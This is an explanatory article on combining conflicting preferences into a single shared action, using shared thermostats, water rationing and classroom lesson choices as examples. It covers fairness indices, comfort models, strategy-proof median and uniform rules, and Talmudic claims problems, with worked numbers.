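# Combining Conflicting Preferences into One Shared Action in Homes, Resource Systems and Classrooms

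## How several people's preferences become one action

Some automated systems serve several people at once but can take only one action. Suppose three people share a house with a single thermostat. One is asleep and would be most comfortable at 62°F, one is working at a desk and wants 67°F, and one is relaxing and wants 77°F. The thermostat can hold the house at only one temperature, called the set-point, so somebody will be too warm or too cold. A water utility with less water than its households want has a similar problem, as does a class in which every pupil must follow the same lesson in the same format.

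The controller in such a setting is a human-in-the-loop system, meaning that it senses or asks what people want and adjusts its actions accordingly. Person i's desired action, d_i, is the one they would choose for the shared environment at that moment. The global action is the single action, or division of a resource, that applies to everyone. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the desired actions into the global action.

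The temperatures above come from *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023), which simulated a house like this. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), a review of 541 studies of home heating, points out that the two main comfort standards, ISO 7730 and ASHRAE 55, give reference conditions but do not specify whose preference should govern a shared home.

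### The control loop

The controller first estimates each person's desired action, either by asking or by inferring it. In the simulated house, it works out what each resident is doing and derives a set-point from that. The controller then combines the estimates under the aggregation rule, sends the result to the equipment, observes the effect and begins again. Zhao and colleagues ran 15,000 time steps over 62.5 simulated days, or one every six minutes.

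Observing the effect requires some test of whether a person got what they wanted. The usual test is a tolerance, τ, meaning how far the global action a may lie from a person's desired action while that person still counts as satisfied:

|d_i − a| ≤ τ

A person's satisfaction rate is the share of decisions that pass this test. Zhao and colleagues set τ to 2.5 for heating, and for water they set it to 20% of a household's demand. For lessons they don't use a distance, and instead count a pupil as satisfied when a score for the pupil's learning state is above zero.

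The heating test is looser than it looks because it compares the temperature a person wants with the set-point, not with the room's actual temperature. The simulated thermostat lets the house drift 2.5°C (4.5°F) to either side of the set-point. If the tolerance is in Fahrenheit, as the set-points are, a resident can count as satisfied in a room 7°F away from what they want.

With real people, the controller can also monitor overrides, when someone manually changes the setting. Overrides are hard to interpret. According to Korus-Du and colleagues, the same override may mean that the system predicted badly, that the household has reached a compromise, that someone is looking after a frail relative, or that the heating schedule costs too much.

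### Three forms of the problem

Zhao and colleagues sort these problems by the form of the global action. In each form, person i has a weight w_i from 0 to 1 that sets how much their preference counts, and the weights add up to 1.

Where the action is a number, such as a set-point, it is the weighted average of the desired actions:

a = Σ w_i d_i

With weights of 0.5 for the sleeper, 0.3 for the worker and 0.2 for the person relaxing, the thermostat goes to 31 + 20.1 + 15.4 = 66.5°F.

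Where the action divides a limited resource R, each person gets a weighted share of it:

a = (w_1 R, w_2 R, ..., w_N R)

Where the action is one option from a list, no average exists. Nothing lies halfway between a rest break and a lesson in virtual reality. The controller therefore picks one person's desired action and applies it to everybody. To choose, it works out k_i, the effect that person i's desired action would have on all the *other* people, and takes the action with the largest weighted effect. In their 2024 conference version Zhao and colleagues write this as

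a = argmax over d_i of (w_1 k_1, w_2 k_2, ..., w_N k_N)

In the classroom example, the options are a short break, headsets on and headsets off. A pupil's state combines alertness, fatigue and dizziness, and each state has a value. k_i is the total change in value that pupil i's choice would cause for the other two pupils. Suppose k_i is 2, −1 and 4 for the three pupils. The third pupil's choice wins if the weights are equal, but with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted effects are 1.4, −0.1 and 0.8, so the first pupil's choice wins.

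Weight does not mean quite the same thing in this formula as it does for a thermostat. If a pupil's preferred action would set the others back, k_i is negative, and giving that pupil more weight makes their choice less likely to win. If all the effects are negative, a choice can win because its pupil's weight is small enough.

Dividing a supply also differs from the other two forms because people can receive different amounts. A controller can therefore favour one household openly and by a known quantity of water. A set-point or a lesson format is the same for everyone, so a controller can favour the sleeper only by cooling the house for the person on the sofa too.

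### The simple rules

Most studies compare a proposed rule with a few simple ones. The mean gives everyone equal weight. The median is the middle value, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. Majority rule selects the option that more than half the people want, and produces no result if there isn't one. Turn-taking, which engineering papers call "round robin", gives each person their desired action in rotation.

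In the house with three residents, the mean is 68.7°F and the median is 67°F. With a tolerance of 2.5°F, both satisfy only the worker. Turn-taking cycles through 62, 67 and 77°F, so it satisfies each resident at a third of the decisions. A set-point of 64.5°F satisfies as many people as possible at every decision, because it is exactly 2.5°F from the temperatures the sleeper and the worker prefer. It is a weighted average that gives those two half the weight each and the person relaxing none.

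For water the simple rules need some adapting. Take three households that want 10, 20 and 30 gallons when only 30 are available:

| Rule | Household wanting 10 | Household wanting 20 | Household wanting 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Split in proportion to demand | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Turn-taking, smallest household's turn | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn-taking, middle household's turn | 5 | 20 | 5 |
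| Turn-taking, largest household's turn | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Turn-taking here follows Zhao and colleagues' version, in which the household whose turn it is gets its full demand and the others share the rest equally. Over a full cycle, the households average 5, 10 and 15 gallons, the same as under the proportional split. But two of them go without water for part of the cycle, which matters a good deal if they have no tank.

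In the classroom, the three desired actions can't be averaged, so the one with the median weighted effect replaces the mean.

### Scoring fairness

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it is 0 when all the amounts are equal. For amounts of 1, 3 and 5 gallons, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.63, so the coefficient is 0.54. This calculation divides the sum of the squared deviations by n. Zhao and colleagues divide it by n − 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The difference is negligible in a population of thousands, but among three people dividing by n − 1 raises the coefficient by more than a fifth.

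Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, wanted a score with a fixed range, and proposed what people now call Jain's index:

J = (Σ x_i)² / (n Σ x_i²)

For the same three amounts, Jain's index is 9² / (3 × 35) = 0.77. In their example, $20 is shared among 100 people. Giving everyone 20 cents produces an index of 1, and giving ten people $2 each and the rest nothing produces 0.10. In general, paying k of n people equally and the rest nothing produces k/n. The index equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, with the standard deviation calculated using n, so for a given group both measures rank allocations by fairness in the same order. The lowest possible index is 1/n, so a score of 0.33 for three people means that one of them got everything, not that the split was partly fair.

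Jensen–Shannon divergence compares whole distributions. It takes the average of two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and halves the total. Suppose one person is satisfied at every decision and another at half of them. Their shares of satisfied and unsatisfied decisions are (1, 0) and (½, ½), which average to (¾, ¼). The first lies log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits from the average and the second 0.208 bits, so the divergence is 0.31 bits. Identical distributions score 0, and distributions with no overlap score 1 bit. The measure ignores how far apart the values themselves are. Two people whose satisfaction rates stay close to 60% and 62% without ever overlapping can score a full bit, just as they would at 10% and 90%.

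All of these scores measure only equality. Three people who are each satisfied with one decision in ten get a perfect score on all of them, so a fairness score means little without the satisfaction rates beside it.

The score also depends on what quantity goes into the formula. Jain and colleagues leave this choice open, noting that there is "little agreement among researchers as to what should be equalized". One option they suggest is the fraction of each person's demand that the allocation meets, capped at 1 because getting more than enough makes nobody happier. In the water example, this choice changes which split scores higher. The equal split scores 1 and the proportional split 0.86 when the formula uses gallons received, but the equal split scores 0.82 and the proportional split 1 when it uses the fraction of demand met.

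Zhao and colleagues call equal treatment "equality" and equal outcomes "equity". Turn-taking treats people equally, but whether their outcomes are equal depends on who agrees with whom. If two residents want 67°F and a third wants 77°F, equal turns satisfy the first two at two decisions in three and the third at only one in three. Some people would call that unfair to the minority, while others would say a third of the household should get a third of the turns.

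Fairness over time complicates this further, because it depends on how each person's gains and losses add up across many decisions. A majority vote can seem fair on any one day but unfair over a term if the same two pupils outvote the third every day.

### Predicted Mean Vote

Heating studies often score the temperature with a formula instead of finding out what people want. Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), devised by P. O. Fanger, takes air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surroundings, air speed, humidity, activity and clothing, and returns a number from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Values between −0.5 and +0.5 count as comfortable. Researchers still judge controllers by this band. For example, *ThermoLLM* (2026), which describes a controller built on a large language model, reports how often PMV falls outside it, and notes that an earlier study has lower violation rates because it allowed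 a wider band of ±0.7.

PMV predicts the average vote of a large group, but studies of shared control tend to compute it separately for each resident, and it predicts individual votes poorly. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* checked the formula against the largest international database of comfort surveys and found that it matched people's reported sensation 34% of the time, with an average error of one point on the scale. A model that used only air temperature did better on the same data. In a Chinese database of 41,977 records, *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* found 41% accuracy in air-conditioned buildings and 32% in buildings running without heating or cooling. A good PMV score in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that any particular resident would be comfortable.

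### What counts as reliable

A rule that is fair in theory can still fail in a house. A rule is reliable if it still works when the controller misjudges what people want, when people misreport their preferences or change them, and when the equipment responds slowly.

Systems normally misjudge people's preferences. Models trained on one person's own answers beat PMV, but they need 60 to 200 answers per person, according to *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's field study, a smartwatch asked 72 people seven times a day whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or as they were. At that rate, someone who answered every prompt would take between nine days and a month to provide enough data for a personal model. Pooling data from similar people had been proposed as a shortcut, but it failed in the replication. On a score that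 counts rare answers as heavily as common ones, the pooled models did worse than random guesses drawn from the overall mix of answers.

Even a sensible way of pooling estimates cannot make up for differences in people's circumstances. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) tested several ways of combining PMV across the people in a room, including a weighted average. Under every method, no more than 70% of participants, on average, reported feeling neither warm nor cool. A single number for the room could not capture the effects of where people sat and how the air moved.

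People can misreport their preferences deliberately. If the temperature is set to the mean of the requests, the person who wants 77°F can get it by asking for 102°F, provided the other two answer honestly. People can also misreport out of deference. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) models three people with different clothing and activities, whose stated views mix their own comfort with that of the others. The second person's stated view is 60% the first person's comfort, 30% the third's and only 10% their own. A controller that took those answers at face value would mainly serve the first person but record all three as satisfied.

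*FaiR-IoT* (2021) distinguishes changes in one person's preferences over time from differences between people, and treats conflict among people who share a system as a further problem. In the simulated house, a person who wants 62°F while asleep wants 72°F while doing housework, so weights that suited the household an hour ago may now favour the wrong person.

Slow equipment weakens the link between a decision and its effect. As Korus-Du and colleagues note, adjusting a thermostat can change energy use at once, while the room temperature takes much longer to follow. Smart thermostats can compensate by heating in advance, but only if they predict the routine correctly; otherwise they warm empty rooms. The delay is a particular problem for turn-taking. A set-point that changes every six minutes, from 62 to 67 to 77°F, gives each resident a fair turn in principle, but in most houses the air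 would probably stay somewhere in the middle, and the sleeper and the person on the sofa might never feel their turns.

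## What theory shows about averaging numerical preferences

The mean, the median and the midpoint between the two most extreme requests are all reasonable ways to pick one number for a group. They differ in which measure of distance they make as small as possible. Take a house in which two residents want 62°F and the third wants 77°F, with a tolerance of 2.5°F:

| Set-point | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances | Largest distance | Residents satisfied |
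|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 67°F | 150 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Median, 62°F | 225 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Midpoint, 69.5°F | 168.75 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to people's preferences, because the slope of that sum, 2Σ(a − d_i), is zero exactly when a is the mean. The median minimises the sum of the distances themselves. For example, raising the set-point from 62 to 63°F moves it a degree further from two people's preferences and a degree closer to one person's, so the total rises by one degree. The midpoint between the lowest and highest preferences minimises the largest distance, because moving towards either extreme increases the distance to the other.

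Choosing among them therefore means deciding how discomfort grows with distance. Being 10 degrees off is four times as bad as being 5 degrees off under squared distances, and twice as bad under plain distances. If only the largest distance matters, nobody counts except the person furthest from what they want.

The mean and the midpoint both fall between the two camps, at temperatures nobody wants. With an odd number of people, the median always equals somebody's request, so it satisfies at least one person, but it doesn't depend on how far away the other requests are. The third resident could want 90°F and the median would still be 62°F. No set-point satisfies all three, because two people can both be within 2.5 degrees of the same temperature only if their requests are at most 5 degrees apart.

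### Averaging temperatures or adding utilities

A weighted average combines what people ask for. Economists and philosophers more often combine utilities, which are numbers that measure how good an outcome is for each person, and choose the action a that maximizes the weighted sum Σ w_i u_i(a). The two procedures look alike but can give quite different set-points.

The weighted average of the residents' preferences, Σ w_i d_i, maximizes the weighted sum of their utilities if each resident's utility falls with the square of the distance from their preference, u_i(a) = −(a − d_i)². If utility falls in proportion to the distance instead, the best action is a weighted median. For example, if two residents with weights of 0.3 each prefer 62°F and a third with a weight of 0.4 prefers 77°F, the weighted average is 68°F but the weighted median is 62°F. The median stays at 62°F until the third resident's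 weight passes 0.5, when it jumps to 77°F. If utility is 1 within 2.5°F of a resident's preference and 0 outside that range, every set-point from 59.5 to 64.5°F is equally good.

Even when discomfort is measured by squared distance, the weights on residents' utilities need not match the weights on their preferred temperatures. If the third resident's discomfort grows twice as fast as the others', equal weights on utilities give weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ on temperatures, and the set-point is 69.5°F. The weights a controller puts on set-points, whether equal or learned, therefore also imply an assumption about how much each person minds being away from their preferred temperature.

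### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Utility here means a number derived from a person's preferences among gambles. Let the third resident's utility be 1 at 77°F and 0 at 62°F. Their utility at 67°F is then the probability p that makes them indifferent between 67°F for certain and a gamble that gives 77°F with probability p and 62°F otherwise. A p of 5/9 fits the squared-distance formula, and a p of 1/3 fits plain distance. Whether 67 or 62°F is the better compromise thus depends partly on how people feel about gambling with the temperature, and thermostats don't collect that information.

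Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people, with three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. For instance, the ranking covers every pair of gambles and contains no cycles.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better for the group, obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

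The overall ranking therefore orders gambles by the expected value of a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's original version used a weaker third condition, which applied only when everyone was indifferent between two gambles, so it did not guarantee positive weights.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the result with two people, Ann and Bob, and some fruit. The same steps work if Ann and Bob have separately heated rooms. Suppose one coin toss decides whether both rooms are warm or both are cold, and another decides which one of the two is warm. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of a warm room under either gamble, so by the third condition the two gambles are equally good overall. If two cold rooms have a value of 0, the value of two warm rooms must therefore equal the value of warming only Ann's plus the value of warming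 only Bob's. When only Ann's room is at stake, the overall ranking must match hers, so the overall value is her utility times a constant, which is her weight.

In a house with one thermostat, though, nobody can warm Ann without warming Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethics can consider merely possible situations. The theorem also holds without such separate outcomes, but then the weights are not unique. For example, if the two residents who want 62°F have the same utilities, weights of ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ rank every shared set-point in the same order as weights of ½, ⅙ and ⅓.

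Greaves notes that people who value equality have a reason to reject the third condition, because it treats the two coin tosses as equally good even though one always leaves Ann and Bob equal and the other never does. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition. If warming Ann's room is as good as warming Bob's, then under a weighted sum, tossing a coin between them is no better than choosing Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. This objection is a problem for anyone who wants to defend turn-taking with Harsanyi's theorem.

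Amartya Sen grants the theorem's conditions but disputes what its conclusion means, because utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each would have a total utility of 4.5, against 3.2 if one had 10 units and the other none. Adding utilities would then favour the worse off instead of counting every unit of well-being equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen and think Harsanyi needs a further premise linking utility to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take Harsanyi's side in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They posit a ranking of riskless options by total utility and show that an observer who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that total. Greaves considers the dispute mostly verbal, because "well-being" had no exact quantitative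 meaning before decision theory supplied one.

### Comparing one person's discomfort with another's

The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they should be. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit. Doubling all the third resident's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until everyone's utility is in the same unit. A controller that averages set-points uses the degree as that unit, which assumes that a degree matters equally to everyone.

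In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes two ways of comparing people's utilities. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether one person would gain more from an extra degree than another would lose. Protecting whoever is worst off requires comparing levels. If the distances in the table are meant to represent discomfort, the mean depends on comparing differences and the midpoint on comparing levels.

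Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that neither kind of comparison is meaningful, since nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi answers that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless. To judge how someone else would feel, one has to consider both their situation and the tastes that their genes, upbringing and experience have given them. He concedes that this can fail for pleasures like that of very esoteric art, but thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and hardships, which surely include a cold bedroom.

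In practice, averaging still requires a common unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this unit counts the same improvement as a larger gain for more sensitive people. If one resident notices every half degree and another only whole degrees, the first would in effect have twice the weight. That may be right if the first resident really does suffer twice as much, but it also gives everyone a reason to claim to be sensitive.

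### Misreporting and the median

If the resident who wants 77°F reports 80 instead, the mean rises from 67 to 68°F. Under a weighted average, a person with weight w_i who exaggerates by e degrees moves the set-point by w_i × e, so the people with the most weight also have the most to gain from exaggerating. The midpoint between the lowest and highest reports is even easier to manipulate, because it moves by half of any exaggeration at either extreme. The same resident could get the full 77°F by reporting 92 under the midpoint, but would have to report 107 under the mean.

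When everyone exaggerates, the average depends more on the thermostat's limits than on what people want. If the thermostat accepts requests from 60 to 80°F, the two residents who want it cooler will both ask for 60 and the third will ask for 80, which averages 66.7°F. If it accepts 50 to 90°F, the same three people end up at 63.3°F.

The third resident cannot change the median, since the other two agree on 62°F. In a house where people want 62, 67 and 77°F, the resident who wants 77°F could only move the median away from 77°F. For example, a report of 60°F would lower it from 67 to 62°F.

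Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which rules resist this kind of misreporting. He assumed single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite value and, of any two values on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. This assumption still allows people to mind being too hot more than being too cold.

Some rules ask each of n people only for their favourite value, treat everyone alike, and never choose a value when another would be better for everyone. Moulin proved that such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, which economists call phantom voters. With three residents there are two phantoms. If one is at the bottom of the dial and the other at the top, the result is the ordinary median. If both are at the bottom, the result is always the lowest request. With phantoms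 at 66 and 70°F, the example house gets 66°F, so a designer can pull the result towards the middle without giving anyone a reason to lie. The designer has to fix the phantoms in advance, because phantoms that depend on one week's requests give people a reason to exaggerate that week.

*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) gives a full proof and extends the result to any set of available numbers, such as the whole degrees on a thermostat. The half of the proof showing that you can't gain by misreporting is short. If the outcome is already your favourite, you have nothing to gain. If it is below your favourite, you want to raise it, but your truthful report is already above the median, so raising your report changes nothing and lowering it can only lower the outcome. The same argument works in reverse if the outcome is above your favourite.

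The other half shows that no other rule works. Weymark shows that when everybody else's reports are held fixed, the outcomes one person can bring about by varying their own report form an interval. The rule has to give that person their favourite point in the interval, because otherwise they would lie to get it. For single-peaked preferences, that point is the median of three numbers: the person's favourite value and the two ends of the interval. Extending this from one person to n gives a formula with 2ⁿ fixed numbers, one for every subset of the group. If the rule treats everyone alike, only the size of the subset matters, which leaves n + 1 numbers. If the rule must also never choose an outcome that is worse for everyone than another, two of these numbers have to be at the ends of the scale, where they cancel out, leaving n − 1.

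### What honesty costs

Strategy-proof rules cannot always achieve what the mean and the midpoint achieve. Computer scientists have measured this loss in a mathematically equivalent problem, choosing where on a road to build one facility that everyone must travel to. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) reports that no strategy-proof rule without randomness can guarantee a largest distance less than twice the optimum. In the example house, the largest distance is 15 degrees with the median and 7.5 with the midpoint, which is exactly that ratio.

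*Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location and the Mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (2011) proves that the median's sum of squared distances is at most twice the minimum, and that no deterministic strategy-proof rule has a better guarantee. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that the median also has the best guarantee among such rules for a family of distance measures ranging from the sum of distances to the largest distance.

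Randomization can lower the factor for squared distances to 1.5, which the 2011 paper shows is the lowest possible. One way to reach it is to toss a coin, using the mean on heads and one randomly chosen person's request on tails. If the third resident reports 80 instead of 77, the mean moves one degree closer to what they want, but it is used only half the time. One time in six, the house is set to 80°F, which is 3 degrees too hot for them. The expected gain and loss are both half a degree, so lying brings no benefit if discomfort is proportional to the distance from their preferred temperature.

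Some systems set two numbers together, such as temperature and brightness. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) shows that choosing the point with the smallest total distance to people's preferred points is then no longer strategy-proof. Taking the median of each number separately remains strategy-proof, and for three people the total distance is at most 12% above the smallest possible.

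### Where real preferences strain the assumption

A tolerance gives a person's preferences a plateau instead of a single peak. If the two cooler residents are equally happy anywhere between 59.5 and 64.5°F, then choosing 64.5°F instead of the median, 62°F, leaves them no worse off and brings the house 2.5 degrees closer to what the third resident wants. The median is still safe against lying, but it misses an improvement that nobody would object to. To find that improvement, a controller has to ask people for their tolerance as well as their favourite temperature, and they can misreport the tolerance. Anyone who secretly likes 62°F a little better than 64.5°F has a reason to claim that only 62°F is acceptable.

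Moulin's result also applies to one decision at a time, with fixed preferences, whereas the temperature people want changes with what they are doing. A controller can handle these changes by asking again each time, provided that today's answers don't affect tomorrow's decisions. A controller that gives people more weight after a run of bad outcomes breaks that condition, because complaining now can benefit them later.

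Some preferences have two peaks. Someone might like 72°F in a T-shirt or 60°F under a duvet, and dislike anything in between. If two other people want 62°F and 66°F, honestly reporting 72°F gives a median of 66°F, while reporting 60°F gives 62°F, which this person prefers.

Preferences may instead be simpler than Moulin assumed. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that if people mind a degree too hot exactly as much as a degree too cold, some additional rules become strategy-proof. The mean is still not strategy-proof, because the third resident gains from reporting 80.

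### Three building controllers

Engineers have proposed several alternatives to setting a shared temperature at the plain mean or median of occupants' preferences. In *Humans-in-the-Building*, Wang, Tang and Schenato (2024) give each simulated occupant a remote control with three buttons: "cold" counts as +1, "comfortable" as 0 and "hot" as −1. The controller looks for temperatures at which the signals add up to zero and, to save energy, picks the one closest to the outdoor temperature.

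This amounts to minimising the total number of degrees by which the room falls outside people's tolerances. If people have no tolerance, the result is the median of their preferred temperatures. In the example house, the sum never reaches zero. It is +1 up to 64.5°F, where only the third resident is cold, and −1 just above that, where the other two are hot and the third is still cold. A controller that heats when the sum is positive and cools when it is negative would hover around 64.5°F. Wang and colleagues call a sum of zero fair because equal numbers of people are too hot and too cold. But a button press doesn't show how cold someone is, so a person 15 degrees off counts the same as one 3 degrees off.

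Wang and colleagues' simulation also shows that greater tolerance can leave occupants less comfortable. Four occupants wanted 17, 18, 19.5 and 20°C. When all of them had a tolerance of 1.5°C, the greatest discomfort was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 3°C, it was nearly 0.69, because the controller saved energy by letting the room temperature drift to the edges of the wider range. Occupants who foresaw this would understate their tolerance, and Wang and colleagues leave this strategic behavior for future work.

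*Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (Tekler, Lei and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a controller that tries to satisfy as many occupants as possible. It predicts the temperature range in which each occupant would ask for no change, finds the temperatures that fall within the most ranges, and chooses the highest of them, which saves cooling energy in Singapore. In the example house, this method again gives 64.5°F. In a cold climate, the energy-saving choice would be the lowest of those temperatures, 59.5°F, which would leave the third resident worse off than the median would.

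In a simulated building, using 1,563 answers from 58 people, the rule chose set-points at which more than 98% of occupants, on average, were likely to be comfortable. This is weak evidence about how the rule handles conflict, because the score came from the controller's own comfort model and agreement that high means the predicted ranges nearly always overlapped. When the ranges do not overlap, the rule leaves out the same minority every time, as long as preferences stay the same.

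Gupta and Kar, in *Human-in-the-loop Thermal Management for Smart Buildings*, minimise the cost of energy plus the *squared* distance of the temperature from each person's comfort range. If energy were free, the example house would settle at 67.8°F, which satisfies nobody. In their simulation of a six-zone test building, two occupants with non-overlapping comfort ranges, centred on 24.25 and 26.5°C, ended up at about 25.5°C. The building used 12.1% less energy than one set to the average of the range midpoints, partly because occupants with overlapping ranges got whichever end of the overlap was cheaper.

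In the simplest version, occupants signal only that they are too hot or too cold, and Gupta and Kar acknowledge that this gives occupants no incentive to be truthful. Their consensus method adds prices. The building sends each occupant a target temperature and a price per degree, and the occupant replies with the temperature that minimises the sum of their discomfort and their payment. The building then adjusts the targets and prices until everyone names the same temperature. At that point, each person's price equals the discomfort that one more degree would save them. In the example house with free energy, the third resident would pay 13.3 units per degree and the other two would receive 6.7 each.

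Because the method uses payments, it falls outside Moulin's theorem, which concerns rules without money. But Gupta and Kar assume that occupants take the price as given, which is doubtful with three people because any one of them can shift the price by answering strategically. The method also compares people's discomfort by what they will pay to avoid it. If the payments are in real money, a richer resident can outbid a poorer one who is colder.

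## What theory shows about dividing a limited supply

Economists call it a claims problem when a supply is too small to meet everyone's claims on it. The theory grew out of a puzzle in the Talmud, in which a man dies owing his three wives 100, 200 and 300 and leaves less than the total. O'Neill (1980) put such problems in mathematical form in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, a working paper published in 1982. In 1985 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out a rule that explains the Talmud's answers.

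In the mathematical version, a supply R is divided among people whose claims add up to more than R. Person i claims d_i and receives a share x_i between 0 and d_i, and the shares add up to R. For a controller, the claims are the demands that people report or that the controller estimates.

Suppose a utility has 90 gallons for three households that want 20, 40 and 90, and a household is satisfied once it gets 80% of its demand. The households need at least 16, 32 and 72 gallons, or 120 in all, so no division satisfies all three.

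Equal shares give each household 30 gallons. The first gets 10 more than it wants, while the second misses its threshold by 2. Proportional shares, R × d_i / Σd, are 12, 24 and 54 gallons. Each household gets 60% of its demand, and none is satisfied. Proportional division is nevertheless the most common rule in practice, according to *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023).

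The max-min rule makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A simple filling procedure finds the answer:

1. Raise every household's share from zero at the same speed.
2. When a household reaches its demand, stop raising its share and carry on with the others.
3. Stop when the supply runs out.

In the example, the first household stops at 20 gallons, when the three have used 60 in total. The other two split the remaining 30 equally and end up with 35 each. In general, each person gets the smaller of their demand d_i and a common ceiling λ, here 35. The water would divide the same way if 90 gallons were poured into connected jars of equal width, each as tall as one household's demand. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes more elaborate glassware, designed by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, that represents the Talmud's rule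 in the same way.

The Talmud's rule uses max-min filling until everyone has half their claim, then divides the rest to make losses as equal as possible. An estate of 200 therefore gives the three wives 50, 75 and 75, and an estate of 300 gives them 50, 100 and 150. Another rule equalises losses from the start. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) also discusses a compromise that gives everyone the amount of the smallest claim, then divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim.

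| Rule | Household wanting 20 | Household wanting 40 | Household wanting 90 | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Proportional | 12 | 24 | 54 | 0 |
| Max-min | 20 | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Talmud | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Compromise | 20 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 |

Max-min does well by this measure because small demands take little of the supply to meet. But the ranking depends heavily on the threshold. If 60% of a household's demand were enough to satisfy it, proportional shares would satisfy all three households, while max-min would still satisfy only two.

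The result also depends on whether the water is divided among households or among people. If the three households have two, four and nine members who each want 10 gallons, max-min among the fifteen people gives each person 6 gallons. The households then get 12, 24 and 54 gallons, which are also their proportional shares. Proportional division is therefore much easier to defend when large demands come from large families than when they come from filling swimming pools.

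### Exaggerated demands

If the third household claims 180 gallons instead of 90, its proportional share rises from 54 to 67.5 gallons, and the other two shares fall to 7.5 and 15. Under max-min it still gets 35, because the filling stops at 35 for any claim above that.

Capping claims at the size of the supply doesn't solve the problem. The second household can claim 90 and get 40.5 gallons, slightly more than it wants. If everyone exaggerates, the two larger households both claim 90, and the first has to claim 51.4 to get its 20. Nobody can then gain by changing their claim. The division is 20, 35 and 35, the same as under max-min, but the utility no longer knows what anyone needs.

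In *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, Sprumont (1991) proved that only one rule, the uniform rule, is strategy-proof (nobody gains by lying), efficient (no other division is better for someone and worse for nobody) and anonymous (names don't matter). Like Moulin, he assumed single-peaked preferences, in this case over the size of each person's own share. In a shortage, the uniform rule is the max-min rule. When there is too much and it all has to be taken, each person gets the *larger* of their favourite amount and a common floor, so 180 gallons would be divided into 45, 45 and 90.

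Two households share 90 gallons under a rule that never rewards a false claim. If both want all 90, anonymity gives them 45 each. If the first wants only 60 and the second still wants 90, the first must get exactly 45. It would claim 90 if claiming 60 got it less, and a household that really wanted 90 would claim 60 if that got it more.

Suppose instead that the first household wants 30. Efficiency rules out giving it more, since the other household could use the excess. If it got only 25 and hated running short, it would claim 90 to get 45. The rule must therefore give such a household the full 30. Any other household that wants 30 must also get 30, because it could otherwise copy that household's report.

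*Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible* (Weymark, 1999) shows that the theorem still holds when preferences need not be continuous. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) extends it to supplies with additional constraints that treat everyone alike, such as a limit on the largest share. For groups of two to six people, again only one rule is efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof.

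Another argument for the uniform rule applies even if nobody would lie. *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule* (de Frutos and Massó, 1995) shows that the rule gives the most equal of all efficient divisions, in the sense of Lorenz dominance. In the example, the smallest share is 20 gallons and the two smallest add up to 55, and no other efficient division has a higher figure for either. Giving everyone the same amount would be more equal, but it would waste 10 gallons.

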